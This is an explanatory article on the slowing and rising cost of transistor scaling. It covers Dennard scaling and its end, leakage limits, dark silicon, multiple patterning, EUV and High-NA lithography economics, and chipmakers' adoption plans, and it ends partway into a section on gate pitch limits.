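# The rising cost and research effort of making transistors smaller

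## What shrinking a transistor used to deliver, and why part of it ended

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts, and a processor is a piece of silicon containing millions or billions of them, wired together. Chipmakers kept the doubling going for about half a century, largely by making each transistor smaller. Each doubling also needed more research, more expensive machines and bigger factories than the one before, and engineers and economists disagree about how much longer the effort will be worthwhile. Part of the disagreement is over what a smaller transistor is good for. Until about 2005, a smaller transistor was cheaper, faster and used less power. Since then, shrinking transistors has no longer brought all three gains together.

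### Transistors, wafers and nodes

In the kind of transistor used in nearly all digital chips, current flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a short strip of silicon called the channel. A third electrode, the gate, sits on top of the channel, separated from it by a very thin insulator. A voltage on the gate makes charge carriers gather underneath, so the channel conducts. When the voltage is removed, they disperse. The gate voltage at which the channel starts to conduct substantially is the threshold voltage. The chip's supply voltage must be well above the threshold, because the difference between them determines how much current a transistor delivers and so how quickly it can switch the next one.

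Engineers also use "gate" to mean a logic gate, a small group of transistors that computes a simple function, such as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. Since the 1980s designers have built logic gates in a style known as CMOS, from pairs of transistors of opposite types. One transistor of the pair connects the output to the supply and the other connects it to ground, but never both at once, so the circuit draws current almost only while its output is changing. The energy of a change is proportional to C × V², where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge per volt that the wires and gates on the output take up. Halving the voltage therefore cuts the energy of each operation to a quarter. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a National Research Council committee study of why computers were no longer speeding up as before, estimates that the move to CMOS cut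 the power of a computation more than thirtyfold.

A fab (short for fabrication plant) makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. It prints each layer's pattern with light (lithography), then adds or etches away material. After the last layer, it cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. Much of the cost is per wafer, so fitting more working transistors on a wafer makes each one cheaper, as long as the wafer itself doesn't become more expensive.

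A node is a generation of manufacturing process. Nodes used to be named after a length, such as 2 µm, 0.5 µm or 130 nm, which was roughly the size of the smallest feature on the chip (a micrometre, µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre, and a nanometre, nm, is a thousandth of a micrometre). The match loosened fairly early. At the 90 nm node, the gates of fast transistors were already only 50 to 70 nm long. The names have kept shrinking since, to N3 and N2 at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and to A14 and A10 on the roadmap of imec, a Belgian research centre, where A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. In his Tom's Hardware report on that roadmap, *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, Paul Alcorn cautions that the figures often do not match the physical dimensions on the chip. Buyers can now learn from a node's name which process is newer, but they have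 to look up density, speed and power to learn how much better it is.

### Four trends under one name

People use "Moore's law" for at least four trends, and much of the argument over whether the law is dead comes from mixing them up. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. Speed is how many times a second a transistor can switch, which limits the processor's clock rate. Power here means the energy a chip uses for each operation. Cost per transistor is the cost of a processed wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. For about thirty years all four improved together, so the loose usage did little harm.

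Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the early chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, described a trade-off in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share one piece of silicon and one package. But with too many components, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. His original statement was therefore about the doubling of this lowest-cost number, not of the largest number that could fit on a chip.

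Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the growth of about 65,000-fold since 1959 in the number of components on the most complex chips. Bigger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines, down from 25 µm in 1961 to 5 µm, for another 32 or so. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to better circuits and devices, as designers had given more of the surface to working components and less to isolation and wiring. Better layout therefore contributed more than finer lines over this period. Moore thought layout could add perhaps another factor of four, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum's *1965* gives a different reason from Moore's own, that his newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips.

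Later versions moved further from the original. Mollick (2006) points out that Moore had to restate the law after ten years, which fits poorly with its reputation in the industry as "the only stable ruler". The popular figure of 18 months comes from David House, an Intel executive, rather than from Moore, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*. House was forecasting performance, which grows with both the number of transistors and their speed. Intel's *Press Kit* now defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Under that definition, the law can fail because of rising costs even if the transistor count keeps doubling, and whether this has happened is disputed.

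### Why smaller also meant faster, at the same heat

Moore remarked in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit of area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) at IBM worked out the rules for doing this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. They divided every voltage and every length, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor, κ (kappa). They also increased the doping, which is the concentration of impurity atoms that gives silicon its electrical character, by a factor of κ. Because the strength of an electric field is voltage divided by distance, the fields inside the device stay the same, the charge carriers move at the same speed, and the small transistor behaves as a scale model of the large one.

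Each new node has typically used a κ of about 1.4, chosen because 1.4 squared is about 2. Length and width both fall to 1/1.4, or 0.71, of their previous values, so the transistor's area falls to 0.51 and twice as many fit in the same space. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls to 0.51/0.71, or 0.71. The time to switch is the charge to move, C × V, divided by the current. Charge falls to 0.51 and current to 0.71, so the delay falls to 0.71 and the clock can run 1.4 times faster. The energy of one switching event, C × V², falls to 0.71 × 0.51, or 0.36. Power is that energy times the number of events per second, so it falls to 0.36 × 1.4, or 0.51. Each transistor uses half the power in half the area, so power per unit of area does not change.

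If the supply voltage stays the same instead, area, capacitance and (by assumption) clock speed change exactly as before, but V² no longer falls. The energy per event therefore drops only to 0.71 of its previous value, and the faster clock cancels that saving, so each transistor uses as much power as its predecessor. With twice as many transistors per square millimetre, power per square millimetre doubles.

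| After one generation (κ = 1.4), relative to before | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Area of a transistor | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Capacitance | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Supply voltage | 0.71 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switching event (C × V²) | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | about 2 |

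Under Dennard's rules, a 100-watt chip would have a successor of the same size with twice as many transistors and a clock 1.4 times faster, still using 100 watts. The successor would do 2.8 times as much switching for the same heat. If the voltage stayed fixed, it would need 200 watts, and the chip after it 400. If the clock speed also stayed fixed, power per unit of area would rise by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2.

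Dennard and colleagues tested the recipe with κ = 5. They compared a transistor with a 5 µm channel and a 100 nm insulator to one with a 1 µm channel and a 20 nm insulator, and the measured curves of current against voltage lay close together once they had rescaled the axes by five. (They put the exactness of the match down partly to luck, and other devices showed carriers about ten per cent less mobile in the more heavily doped silicon.)

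They also found that wire delay and leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off, do not scale down. When a wire shrinks by a factor of κ in every dimension, its cross-section shrinks faster than its length, so its resistance rises by κ and a signal takes as long to cross it as before, while the transistors at either end get faster.

### The floor under the voltage

The industry never followed the recipe exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reports that chipmakers kept the supply at 5 V through four generations, from 2 µm in the early 1980s to 0.5 µm in the mid-1990s. They could do this because CMOS had just cut power so much. From 0.5 µm on, the supply voltage fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 V per micrometre, which makes 1.3 V at the 130 nm node. Even then power density kept climbing, and it rose about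 thirtyfold over the period the paper covers. The main cause was that designers doubled the clock frequency each generation instead of multiplying it by 1.4, chiefly by improving circuits and by splitting the processing of each instruction into more and shorter steps. By the early 2000s they had used most of the available cooling capacity. In the National Research Council's data, which run to 2010, no microprocessor uses more than about 130 watts, which the committee took to be the limit of air cooling.

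At that point the voltage stopped falling as well, for a thermodynamic reason. A transistor that is off is a barrier to electrons, and the threshold voltage sets the barrier's height. At any temperature above absolute zero, electrons have a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to get over. The number that do falls exponentially as the barrier rises, on a scale given by kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature this is 26 millivolts (mV). Cutting leakage tenfold therefore requires raising the barrier by at least 26 × ln 10, or 60 mV. Real gates control the barrier imperfectly, so the committee's working figure is about 100 mV.

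Lowering the threshold voltage increases leakage along the same exponential. The committee estimates that current at the threshold is about one microampere per micrometre of transistor width. On that estimate, a chip with 100 million transistors, each one micrometre wide, leaks about a microampere in total at the old threshold of around 800 mV. At 400 mV it leaks ten milliamperes, at 200 mV one ampere, and at 100 mV ten amperes. These figures are for room temperature, and a working processor is hotter and leaks more. Chipmakers could lower the threshold for decades because leakage started so low that nobody noticed a thousandfold increase. By the 90 nm node, leakage had begun to add noticeably to the chip's total power.

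Dennard and colleagues had already noted in 1974 that current below the threshold voltage does not scale. They worried mostly about memory chips, whose cells lose their contents when they leak. They also considered lowering the temperature by the factor κ, but rejected the idea because silicon conducts better when cold, which upsets the other scaling rules. The cooling would have been difficult anyway, since a single generation at κ = 1.4 would take a chip from 300 K to 214 K, or about −59 °C.

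Designers can lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, but the circuit slows down. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 V and the supply drops from 1.2 V to 0.6 V. The energy per switching event falls to a quarter. But the current, which is roughly proportional to the gap between supply and threshold, falls to a third, while the charge to move only halves, so the circuit takes one and a half times as long to switch. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that with the threshold fixed, changing the supply voltage only trades energy against performance. In practice, designers look for the combination of the two voltages that uses the least power at a given speed, and at that optimum leakage is about 30 per cent of the power spent on switching. A good part of the leakage in fast chips is therefore deliberate, since a higher threshold would have needed a higher supply and used more power overall.

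Chipmakers also had little room left to make the gate insulator thinner, as Dennard scaling requires at every step. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) lists a supply of about 1 V and a gate insulator fewer than seven atoms thick as two limits they had reached.

Supply voltage fell from 5 V in the early 1990s to 1.2 V around 2005, according to the essay *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*. It has not gone below 0.7 V since, Tom's Hardware reports. If the old rule of 10 V per micrometre had held, the 22 nm chips of 2012 would have run on 0.22 V, with threshold voltages far below that.

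### Clocks, cores and dark silicon

The rise in clock frequency ended first, at about 3 GHz (three billion cycles a second). Shape of Code dates the end to 2007. A 2009 industry roadmap cited by the National Research Council predicted that the clock frequency of the fastest single processors would at most double per decade from then on, where it had once doubled with each generation.

Users saw processor performance improve more slowly. It grew by 52 per cent a year from 1984 to 2003, according to Richard Jones in Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again*, which uses data from a standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson. At that rate, performance doubled about every 20 months. Growth slowed to 23 per cent a year until about 2011, a doubling time of a little over three years, and then to 9 per cent a year until 2014, a doubling time of eight years. Transistor counts kept rising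 throughout. Jones argues that computing power is what matters to users and the wider economy, and that its rapid growth ended in 2004. His figures stop in 2014 and describe general-purpose processors, so they leave out the specialised chips that have since taken over much heavy computing.

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip, because a single fast core uses power inefficiently. The National Research Council compares two Intel designs after removing the effect of better manufacturing. The Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster than the older i486 but used 23 times the power, so each instruction took about four times the energy. Several slower cores are more efficient. In the example above, the circuit at 0.6 V ran at two thirds of its former speed and used a quarter of the energy per event. Two such circuits together would do a third more work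 than the original for a third of its switching power, though leakage would offset some of the saving. But two cores help only if a programmer can split the work between them, and many programs are long chains of steps in which each step needs the result of the last.

Adding more cores does not get around the limit on heat either. With the voltage fixed, a generation of shrinking cuts the energy of each switching event by a factor of 1.4, so the same power allows 40 per cent more switching. Rambus, a chip company, gives the same figure in its account of the period. But the new chip has twice as many transistors, each able to switch 1.4 times faster. Running them all at full speed would take twice the power that the chip can shed as heat, so half of them have to be off at any moment. If designers leave the clock speed unchanged, they can keep about 70 per cent of the transistors working after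 one generation and a little over a third after three. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon.

A designer can still use this area by filling it with blocks that each do one job very efficiently, and powering only those in use. For chips of the same era, the National Research Council found dedicated circuits to be roughly a thousand times more energy-efficient than general-purpose processors. It also cites an estimate that a supercomputer for climate models would draw 2.5 megawatts with custom chips and 179 with ordinary ones. Unlike the efficiency gains that had once come with each new node, these gains required separate design work for each application. Designing one such chip typically cost 20 to 50 million dollars by the council's 2011 figures, and few products sold in large enough numbers to justify that.

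Transistor density kept rising after 2005. Shape of Code calls Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law, because a chip with ever more transistors and no matching fall in power would eventually melt. That is true of a chip on which everything runs at once and ever faster, and chipmakers avoided the problem by no longer running chips that way. Mark Bohr of Intel, quoted by Rambus, acknowledged that the 1974 rules were no longer enough and said that strained silicon, new insulators, metal gates, and transistors with more than one gate had taken their place. These changes in material and shape kept transistors shrinking and working, but they did not bring back the gains in speed and power that used to come from shrinking alone.

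People who study this record draw four conclusions. Engineers at imec and the leading chipmakers expect density to keep rising through finer printing, new transistor shapes and stacked transistors. Others expect cost to stop the shrinking before physical limits do, at the node where smaller transistors are no longer cheaper. A group of economists concludes from the same half-century that research is becoming less productive, since each doubling has taken far more researchers than the one before. A fourth group argues that chip research is still more productive than research in almost any other field, because even now a doubling of effort has brought several doublings of output.

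## Printing smaller features: from repeated exposures to High-NA EUV

Engineers who expect transistor density to keep rising begin their case with printing, because a fab cannot pack transistors more tightly than it can pattern them. Much of their evidence comes from ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the world's lithography machines, or scanners. ASML's forecasts deserve some caution because it sells these machines, and the machines its customers buy and use are better evidence.

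In a scanner, light falls on a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer at several times its final size. Lenses or mirrors project a reduced image of the mask onto a wafer coated with resist, a light-sensitive film. A developer dissolves the exposed resist, and a plasma then etches the material this uncovers. The fab repeats this process for dozens of layers.

### The limit set by the light

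The optics limit how fine a pattern one exposure can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

"Feature" here means half the pitch of a set of evenly spaced lines, which is the width of one line when lines and gaps are equal. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the resist and the angle of the illumination, and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

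This limit follows from how a mask scatters light. Regular lines on the mask split the light into separate beams, and the optics must capture at least two of them to form an image of the lines on the wafer. In units of numerical aperture (NA), neighbouring beams are wavelength/pitch apart, so finer lines spread them further. Engineers can tilt the illumination to send two neighbouring beams through opposite edges of the lens, 2 × NA apart, which is the widest separation it can accept. The smallest pitch is therefore wavelength/(2 × NA), and the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × wavelength/NA.

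Before EUV, the most advanced scanners used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but ASML's immersion scanners reach 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 at this wavelength. The light already meets the wafer at up to 70 degrees from the vertical, so a wider lens would increase the numerical aperture very little.

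| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Wavelength / NA | Smallest feature | k₁ this implies | Floor at k₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 143 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 | 36 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 41 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 24.5 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 | 6 nm |

The EUV figures of 13 and 8 nm appear in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. That article also gives 30 nm for DUV, but a single DUV exposure cannot print lines finer than 36 nm. Immersion scanners have nearly reached that limit. Standard EUV can still improve somewhat, and ASML's software helps by computing unusual, curved mask shapes that cancel part of the optical distortion.

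So a single immersion exposure can print lines at a pitch as small as about 76 nm, a standard EUV exposure about 26 nm, and a High-NA exposure about 16 nm. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) cites an imec roadmap on which the wiring pitch falls from roughly 40 nm at the N7 node to about 21 nm around N2. The finest wires were therefore already too close together for a single immersion exposure at N7, and at N2 they are too close for a single standard EUV exposure.

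### Several exposures for one pattern

Chipmakers got past the limit by building one pattern from several exposures, called multiple patterning. The limit applies to how close together lines can be in one exposure, but a fab can still make each line narrower by overexposing or trimming it.

Suppose a fab has only immersion scanners and wants lines 20 nm wide at a pitch of 40 nm. It can split the pattern between two masks, each with every other line, at a pitch of 80 nm. The fab covers the layer with a hard mask, a tough film that will hold the pattern, and then with resist. It prints one set of lines and etches it into the hard mask. Then it strips the resist, applies a new coat, prints the other set shifted by 40 nm, and etches again. The hard mask now has all the lines, and a final etch transfers them to the layer below.

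The scanner has to place the second set of lines very accurately. If it lands 3 nm to one side, the gaps between lines alternate between 17 and 23 nm instead of all being 20 nm. Tom's Hardware gives the overlay of a current immersion scanner, meaning its error in placing one pattern on another, as 1.3 nm. If the scanner aligns both exposures to the same older layer and the errors are independent, the error between the two sets is typically √2 × 1.3 nm, or about 1.8 nm.

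Another method avoids aligning one set of lines to the other. The fab prints sacrificial lines 20 nm wide at a pitch of 80 nm and deposits an even film, 20 nm thick, over everything. It then etches straight down until the film remains only on the sides of the lines, and removes the lines. Each line leaves two sidewalls, so there are twice as many lines, at a pitch of 40 nm. The film's thickness sets their width. Repeating the process with the sidewalls as the new sacrificial lines halves the pitch again. But if the original sacrificial lines come out 2 nm too wide, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm.

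The method produces only parallel lines, joined at the ends because the film runs around each sacrificial line. The fab must remove those ends and cut the lines wherever one wire should stop and the next begin. Many of the cuts are too close together for one immersion exposure, so a single layer of wiring can take one exposure for the lines and two or three more for the cuts. Each exposure needs its own mask and adds coating, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring. Each can also cause misalignment or defects.

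Tom's Hardware reports up to 34 patterning steps at 7 nm with immersion scanners against nine with EUV, without saying where the numbers come from. They make sense as counts for the most demanding layers but cannot be totals for a chip, since the same article notes that most patterning steps use immersion scanners even at 3 nm. If EUV prints nine such layers in nine exposures, 34 immersion steps is almost four per layer, which fits one exposure for lines and two or three for cuts. If the chip also had, say, 50 easier exposures, EUV would cut the total from 84 to 59, or by 30 per cent. The effect on yield could still be large. If each step spoiled half a per cent of the chips, 34 steps would leave 84 per cent good and nine steps 96 per cent.

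Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, so the Chinese manufacturer SMIC used DUV multiple patterning to make a 7 nm processor for Huawei. Production takes much longer this way, according to Tom's Hardware, and it is unclear whether enough of the chips work for large-scale sales.

### How an EUV scanner makes and uses its light

EUV light has about one-fourteenth the wavelength of the older light. Nearly everything absorbs it, including glass and air, so the scanner keeps the light in a vacuum and steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror, with an absorbing pattern on top.

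To make the light, a generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber, each less than a third the width of a human hair. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A much stronger pulse then heats the disc to several hundred thousand degrees, which turns it into a plasma that gives off light at 13.5 nm. A curved mirror collects this light and sends it into the scanner.

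An ordinary mirror reflects almost no EUV light at the angles used in a scanner, so the scanner's mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, half the wavelength of the light, so the faint reflections from all the pairs add up. Each mirror still reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so 1 to 2 per cent is left after a dozen reflections.

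The light that reaches the wafer consists of few, energetic photons. Tom's Hardware rates ASML's current High-NA model at a dose of 50 millijoules per square centimetre, which works out at about 34 photons per square nanometre. The same dose of 193 nm light would contain 14 times as many. The resist absorbs only some of the EUV photons, and the number absorbed varies at random from spot to spot, so edges come out rough and occasionally a line breaks or two lines merge. Raising the dose reduces this variation, but as Cutress points out, the scanner then has to expose each spot for longer and prints fewer wafers an hour. The light source therefore largely determines whether an EUV scanner is fast enough to be worth owning.

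The light source was one of the main reasons EUV took so long. Hiroo Kinoshita's group at the Japanese telephone company NTT projected images with EUV light in the mid-1980s. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed a consortium to pay for work at US national laboratories. ASML delivered its first prototype scanners to research centres in 2006, but early sources produced only a few watts, and volume production needed about 250. Samsung and TSMC began selling chips with EUV layers around 2019, more than thirty years after Kinoshita's first images. By then TSMC had already put a 7 nm process into production using only immersion scanners.

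More than a decade ago, Intel stayed with DUV while TSMC bet on EUV. Intel then got stuck on an older process and lost customers to TSMC (Techzine, 2026). Cutress gives the same account and notes that the positions are now reversed, with Intel adopting High-NA first while TSMC waits.

### What wider optics bring, and the smaller field

A High-NA scanner uses the same 13.5 nm light as a standard EUV scanner but has a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. It can print lines 40 per cent narrower, and do in one exposure what otherwise takes two or three. Tom's Hardware reports that a single exposure gives about 2.9 times the density. That is roughly the square of the ratio of the apertures, 2.8, and assumes that only the optics limit the pattern in both directions. A real chip gains much less, because other things also limit how closely transistors can sit.

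Light has to hit the mask at a slant so that the reflected beam does not overlap the incoming one. The wider cone of light would make the two beams overlap unless the slant were steeper, but the mask's layered mirror reflects poorly at steep angles. ASML therefore designed optics that shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, which narrows the cone at the mask. Because the mask is still the standard six-inch size, one exposure covers only half the area it used to. Cutress gives the sizes as 26 by 16.5 mm (429 mm²), compared with 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) before.

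To make a chip bigger than that, a fab must print two halves and join them, which is called stitching. According to Tom's Hardware, the latest High-NA model, the EXE:5200B, handles 175 wafers an hour without stitching and 135 with it. This size limit matters most for the largest chips, which include many AI processors. Hutcheson (2026), in *The New Intel Trinity*, writes that designers who need the full area have "revolted" against High-NA because of it.

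Larger masks would restore the full exposure area. In September 2026, ASML and TSMC announced an industry initiative for 12-inch masks, with a pilot line planned by 2031 and scanners ready for production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). Until then, ASML and Intel say, customers can lay out their chips to fit the smaller area or use Intel's stitching (ASML, 2026).

### Whether one expensive exposure beats two cheaper ones

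A standard EUV scanner costs about $180 million to $200 million, and a High-NA scanner costs $380 million to $400 million. Cutress cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, based on work at IBM, that a High-NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as a standard one.

Prices and speeds alone give nearly the same ratio. Tom's Hardware lists the EXE:5200B at $380 million and 175 wafers an hour, and the standard NXE:3800E at $180 million and about 220. The High-NA machine costs 2.1 times as much, and the standard machine processes 1.26 times as many wafers an hour, so the machine cost per exposure is about 2.7 times higher for High-NA. This is only a rough check because the rated speeds depend on the dose. At a ratio of two and a half, replacing two standard exposures with one High-NA exposure raises the exposure cost, while replacing three lowers it. Cutress reports that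 SemiAnalysis comes to much the same conclusion and expects High-NA to become the cheaper choice for most layers around 2030.

Hutcheson disagrees. He argues that double patterning needs two $200 million scanners to do the work of one $400 million scanner, so the purchase price is the same, but the pair costs more to run and gives lower yields. His comparison leaves out High-NA's lower speed, which accounts for part of its extra cost. His argument about running costs and yield is stronger, since a second patterning pass also needs another mask, another etch and more cleaning. He also asks why makers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers and the most cost-sensitive kind of chip, would choose High-NA if it were too expensive.

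In The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says High-NA is easier to adopt for memory because finished memory chips are smaller. Memory makers therefore avoid most of the cost of High-NA's smaller exposure field. Their orders are good evidence that High-NA can be cost-effective for small chips, but weaker evidence for large processors.

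ASML is also making its standard scanners faster. The NXE:3800F, due in 2027, should handle about 260 wafers an hour, and the roadmap in Tom's Hardware shows a later standard platform handling 400 or more. The High-NA model due at about the same time as the 3800F reaches 190. Over the next year or two, standard scanners would therefore go from 1.26 to 1.37 times as fast as High-NA ones. If prices stayed the same, High-NA would fall slightly further behind on cost per exposure. A chipmaker that waits to adopt High-NA can therefore keep getting cheaper standard exposures.

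### Who is using High-NA, and when others will

Intel is the only company known to sell processors that it makes partly with High-NA. It finished assembling the first commercial High-NA machine, which weighs 165 tons, in Oregon in April 2024. In February 2026 ASML's chief technology officer, Marco Pieters, told Reuters that High-NA machines were ready for high-volume production (*ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips*, 2026).

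The first products followed in July. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using High-NA for certain layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors, built on its 18A process. Intel has qualified those layers on both High-NA and standard EUV scanners, and ASML reports matching yields. That claim comes from the machine's seller and buyer, and neither published the yield figures. Cutress explains that Intel designed 18A to work with standard EUV and is using it to practise for its next process, 14A. Panther Lake is therefore evidence that High-NA works in production, but not that it saves money.

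By September, Intel had processed more than a million wafers on its High-NA machines, including wafers used for machine testing and research as well as production. A single EXE:5200B running nonstop at its rated speed would process a million wafers in about eight months, so the figure is mainly a sign that Intel has kept its machines busy. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter* (2026) adds that High-NA machines are now available for use nearly 90 per cent of the time and that Intel plans to start using them for 14A in 2028.

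TSMC, the largest chip manufacturer and ASML's biggest customer, has resisted High-NA longest. In April 2025 its deputy co-chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, announced that the A14 process would not need it. His reason was that TSMC could keep the number of processing steps similar from one generation to the next, and it tries to add as few masks as possible each time (van Gerven, 2025, *TSMC skips high-NA for A14*). A year later he extended the refusal through 2029 and called the new machines "very, very expensive" (King and Wu, Bloomberg, *TSMC says ASML's latest chipmaking gear is too pricey to use*). The article reports that TSMC owns very few of the machines and uses them only for research. TSMC's A13 process, also due in 2029, stays on standard EUV. Zhang told Reuters that getting this much out of existing machines was a strength of TSMC's research (The Standard, *TSMC shows smaller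 faster chips without a pricey new tool from ASML*).

In a joint announcement with ASML in September 2026, TSMC committed to using High-NA in volume production from 2030. *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (van Gerven, 2026) calls this a major shift for a company that had played down the technology for years. The commitment is consistent with TSMC's April refusal, which only ran through 2029. TSMC has now named a year, and it now expects the number of High-NA layers to grow with each later node. SemiAnalysis expects High-NA to become cheaper for most layers at around the same time.

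Hutcheson had suggested in May that TSMC was actually waiting for larger masks, which he then expected in 2029, and that price was just easier to discuss in public. His explanation is now somewhat weaker, because larger masks are not due in production before 2033 and TSMC intends to start three years earlier with six-inch masks.

Samsung has separate High-NA plans for memory and processors. ASML (2026) and Samsung announced that High-NA will enter volume production of DRAM by 2028, but gave no date for processors. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Eyes High-NA EUV for 1nm around 2030* (2026) cites Korean press coverage of an account by ChangMin Park, a senior Samsung engineer. According to Park, Samsung had hoped to use High-NA for its 2 nm and 1.4 nm processes, but the technology needed more work, and the company now plans to introduce it with its 1 nm process around 2030. Tom's Hardware's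 *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* also reports that the 1.4 nm process will stay on standard EUV. Samsung's timing for processors is therefore about the same as TSMC's, even though Samsung already has two High-NA machines.

SK hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, also aims to produce DRAM with High-NA by 2028, according to a company statement reported in *Aiming to Apply High-NA EUV to DRAM Mass Production by 2028* (Choi, 2026). It installed its first production machine in September 2025. The American memory maker Micron has ordered machines without setting a date. Ten High-NA systems were running at four customers in mid-September 2026, and three more were on their way or being installed, according to *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026).

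The commitments suggest that chipmakers expect finer printing to remain worth paying for. They spent years studying whether stacking and new ways of packaging chips could replace High-NA, according to The Business Times. All the leading chipmakers have now ordered it, but the companies that make the largest chips for outside customers want it only from about 2030, and only for the layers that would otherwise need several exposures.

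### One supplier, and the next step after High-NA

All of these plans depend on ASML, the only company that makes EUV scanners. Nikon and Canon of Japan sell scanners that use the older deep-ultraviolet light. JPMorgan puts ASML's share of the whole lithography market at 94 per cent, while Tom's Hardware puts it at about 83 per cent.

ASML sold 44 standard EUV scanners in 2025 and plans about 65 for 2026, and its capacity plans imply about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. In October 2026 it acknowledged that this would not meet demand in either 2027 or 2028. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) quotes an investor as saying, "ASML itself is now the bottleneck." New prices negotiated with its main customers will start to show in 2027 and take full effect from 2028. Since those customers cannot buy EUV scanners elsewhere, ASML may capture part of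 what each new generation saves them.

Hutcheson notes that since the 1980s, each new generation of lithography has cost about twice as much as the last, and considers this fair because a scanner that doubles density is worth twice as much. Resolution has improved less regularly. The smallest feature shrank by a factor of 2.9 from immersion to standard EUV and by a factor of 1.6 from standard EUV to High-NA.

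ASML's idea for the 2030s, Hyper-NA, would raise the aperture to 0.75. With k₁ at 0.33, as for High-NA, the smallest feature would be 5.9 nm, an improvement by a factor of 1.36. TrendForce, as cited by Tom's Hardware, expects the machine to cost about $720 million. In papers presented in 2026 and covered in Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*, ASML staff argued that a wider aperture keeps reducing the number of masks and the energy used. But at 0.75 the light arrives at such steep angles that part of it cancels out and blurs the image, and the filters that would fix this also block light. Tom's Hardware also describes a source of blur that better optics cannot remove. EUV photons that hit the resist knock loose electrons, which travel about 2 nm before they stop and smear the pattern by about a third of the width of a Hyper-NA line.

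## Denser chips without smaller features: new transistor shapes and stacking

A High-NA scanner can print lines 16 nm apart, but the gates on the newest processors are still nearly 50 nm apart. The gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, has almost stopped shrinking for electrical reasons, so sharper printing would do little to reduce it. Engineers at imec and the chipmakers still expect transistor density to rise because they have other ways to fit more transistors into a square millimetre. Some are in production, but others, including several that the forecasts for the 2030s depend on, exist only in laboratories.

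### Why gates cannot move much closer together

One gate pitch has to hold the gate, an insulating spacer on each side of it, and the metal contact to the source or drain. In a 48 nm pitch, for example, a 15 nm gate and two 6 nm spacers would leave 21 nm for the contact. A narrower contact has more resistance, so it carries less current. A thinner spacer puts the gate closer to the contact, which adds capacitance, so switching takes longer and uses more energy. A shorter gate lets more current leak through the transistor.

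The leakage rises because the drain, as well as the gate, acts on the barrier that holds electrons back when a transistor is off. The drain sits at the supply voltage, and its electric field reaches into the channel. In a long channel the field fades before it gets near the source, but in a short one it lowers the barrier, and the gate can no longer shut the transistor off properly. The change in gate voltage needed to cut leakage tenfold, called the subthreshold swing, then rises above its 60 mV minimum. Engineers use the swing to measure the gate's control.

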